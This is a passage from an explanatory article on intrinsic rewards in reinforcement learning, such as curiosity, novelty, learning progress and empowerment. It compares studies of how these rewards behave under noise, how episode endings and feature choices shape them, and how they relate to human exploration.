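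An agent can also reward itself for learning progress, meaning how much its predictions have improved. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this with a second network, which estimates how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made:

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If the error in a corridor falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. On the television, the average error per dot stays at 0.25, so the reward is about 0.

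The method needs an expected error because individual errors can be misleading. A model that has correctly learned that a sticky door opens 70% of the time has a squared error of 0.09 when the door opens and 0.49 when it doesn't. If the agent compared one attempt with the next, an opening after a failure would look like an improvement of 0.40. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a reward based on such comparisons can produce worse results than random exploration.

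Hou and colleagues compared several rewards in a simulated valley where a car has to build up momentum to climb out. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many each agent reached. In a noisy version of the task, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
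|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress was the most robust, but disagreement covered more when there was no noise, so a designer who chooses between these rewards is partly guessing how noisy the environment will be. Their 6-point difference in the noisy version is small for a test with only five runs per method, since the results for learning progress had a margin of ±14.6 points. Learning progress is also biased against tasks that are hard at first, because a model that isn't improving yet earns the same reward of 0 as one that never will.

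Randomness can attract an agent that already knows everything about its source. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Playing keeps the display on, and the display responds to buttons with partly random output according to a rule the agent knows. Playing teaches the agent nothing about the machine that it couldn't learn after inspecting. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises surprise or empowerment always chooses to play, as does one that maximises a count-based novelty bonus over at least 64 steps. A reward for total undiscounted information gain always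 favours the more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially considers each of them possible. These proofs concern the best policy for each reward, which training might not find.

### Endings and starting points

A curiosity reward based on squared prediction error is never negative. If rewards stop accumulating when a game ends, every extra step the agent survives can only increase its return, so curiosity becomes partly a reward for staying alive. Survival is close to the real goal of many games. Burda and colleagues point out that in Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Negative rewards would give the agent an incentive to lose quickly.

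Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. Their agents treated losing as an ordinary transition to the start of the next game and kept counting the rewards that came afterwards. This weakens the incentive to survive but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an agent is in an area where each step brings a curiosity reward of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying there is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If losing ends the count, the agent gives up all 50. If losing restarts the game and the agent needs 20 unrewarded steps to get back, it can still expect 0.99²⁰ × 50 ≈ 41, so losing reduces its expected total by about 9. Burda and colleagues' agents still avoided dying, in Breakout for example.

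Where an agent restarts also affects some intrinsic rewards more than others. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents in mazes where many one-way passages led back to the same room, much as dying in a video game leads back to the start. Agents that sought surprise or information gain tended to try every action, so they kept ending up in that room. Agents that sought novelty discovered the rest of the maze faster, because frequent visits had made the room less novel.

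The layout of a game can contain task information too. Suppose a designer hangs a different picture every metre along the corridor to the food and leaves the other corridor bare. A curious agent will tend to go towards the food, although its reward doesn't depend on food. If the pictures were in the other corridor, the agent would tend to go the wrong way. Game designers often put new things to see along the path to success, and these remain when the score and the end-of-episode signal are removed.

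### What counts as new

An agent can recognise a state as new only if its features distinguish that state from earlier ones. Suppose the lamp at J can take on any of a million shades, and the agent gets a novelty bonus of 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state. If the features record only the agent's position, the agent gets 0.1 on its hundredth visit to J. If they also record the exact shade, nearly every visit is to a new state, so the same formula gives a bonus of 1 and J remains attractive for a very long time.

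Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features leave out irrelevant detail, sufficient ones keep everything important, and stable ones don't change during training. None of the four types they compared clearly meets all three conditions:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
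| A network trained to compress and reconstruct images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |

Inverse-dynamics features led to higher scores than random features in 55% of the Atari games, so neither type was better everywhere. To choose the better type for a particular game, a designer needs some idea of what matters in it, which is the kind of knowledge unsupervised exploration was supposed to make unnecessary.

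Sometimes features bring in human judgements directly. Pathak and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, which learned to push and grasp objects without a task reward. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions made contact with objects it had not trained on, compared with 17% for random actions. But the arm's images of the table passed through a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Those categories helped determine which differences between images the robot's models could disagree about. The researchers also placed three objects in front of the arm and replaced them by hand when none were left within reach.

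### Skills that differ only in trivial ways

When an agent is rewarded for learning skills that an observer can tell apart, the features the observer sees determine which differences count. With 100 equally likely skills, the highest possible average reward is log 100, or 4.6. A robot can earn this maximum by holding its arm at 100 slightly different angles, without learning to open doors or climb stairs. The designer could show the observer only which room the robot ends up in, so that the skills have to lead to different rooms, but the designer would then be choosing to ignore differences in arm position.

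Such a reward can also discourage the agent from finding things out. Viteri and colleagues examined Diversity Is All You Need, a well-known version of the method that also rewards varied actions. In their small example, one possible first action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every set of skills that maximises the reward takes this action at most half the time. One possible reason is that the result depends on the environment, not the skill, so it doesn't help the observer identify the skill.

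### Comparing intrinsic rewards with human play

If games place novelty along the path to success, agents that do well on intrinsic measures should also tend to score well. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, 26 combinations of agent and game, and then calculated how each had done on three intrinsic measures, so they didn't have to train a new agent for each measure. Input entropy was high if an agent saw many different images equally often. Information gain estimated how much the agent could have learned about which image follows which, and empowerment estimated how much its actions influenced the next image.

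They also measured similarity to human play by dividing the number of images that both the agent and human players had seen by the number that either had seen. If each saw 100 images and 50 were the same, the similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
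| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Input entropy and information gain were better indicators of human-like play than task reward, which had a correlation of 0.67 with human similarity. Correlations with task reward varied between games, ranging from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout but only from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. These figures are rough because each game had only seven agents, but they suggest that how well novelty and success coincide depends on the game.

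Correlations like these can show which measures tend to be high for the same agents, but not that training an agent on input entropy would make it play like a person. Some of the agreement comes from the study's design. An agent that sees more images has more chances to see the ones people saw, and the researchers included an agent that did nothing, which came last on every measure. They also didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

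The measures also depended on the choice of features. Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. In Minecraft, the agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy and information gain, because just turning the camera produces many different images. They suspect that its information gain would have been lower if they had grouped images by content.

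Matusch and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between input entropy and information gain, and inferred that training on either would have similar effects. Simulations by Gruaz and colleagues are a reason for caution about this inference. Surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 when calculated for the same random agent, but agents that pursued one behaved very differently from agents that pursued the other.

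In a later study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown instructions by letting adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a score or stated goal. Players who completed more of the game's achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but information gain had no consistent relation to success. Information gain may be a poor guide because a player can increase it by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

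This supports entropy as a sign of successful exploration but not the earlier ranking of information gain above empowerment. The two studies are not directly comparable, because they estimated information gain differently and the newer one measured achievements instead of similarity to people. Lidayan and colleagues also defined a state by hand as what the player was facing, what they were carrying and whether their health or supplies had just increased. A player who makes more tools passes through more of these states, so some of the link between entropy and achievements comes from the definition. The definition may also explain why active pre-training, which rewards entropy, produced less entropy than the other trained agents. That agent spread its visits according to features it had learned itself, but the researchers measured entropy over the states they had defined.

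### One outcome or one type of experience

Keller and colleagues note that different intrinsic rewards are based on different assumptions about which experience is worth having. Another of Gruaz and colleagues' simulations shows the effect clearly. Every agent explored the same kind of maze, in which one room had partly random transitions, one was easy to enter but hard to leave, one had many exits to distant places, and one had no special property.

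Agents seeking surprise eventually spent much of their time in the random room, while agents seeking novelty visited all places almost equally often. Agents seeking information gain explored widely, then drifted towards random behaviour because there was nothing left to learn. Agents seeking empowerment mostly stayed in familiar areas, since unfamiliar places seemed to offer them no control. When the researchers gave the empowerment-seeking agents a correct model of the maze, they spent most of their time in the room with many exits.

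None of these rewards specified a room. If the designer had swapped the random room with the one that had many exits, the agents that sought surprise would have gone to the random room's new location without any change to their reward. A designer who rewards food in L must change the reward to get the agent to go to R. An external reward therefore biases an agent towards a particular outcome, while an intrinsic reward biases it towards a type of experience whose location depends on the environment.
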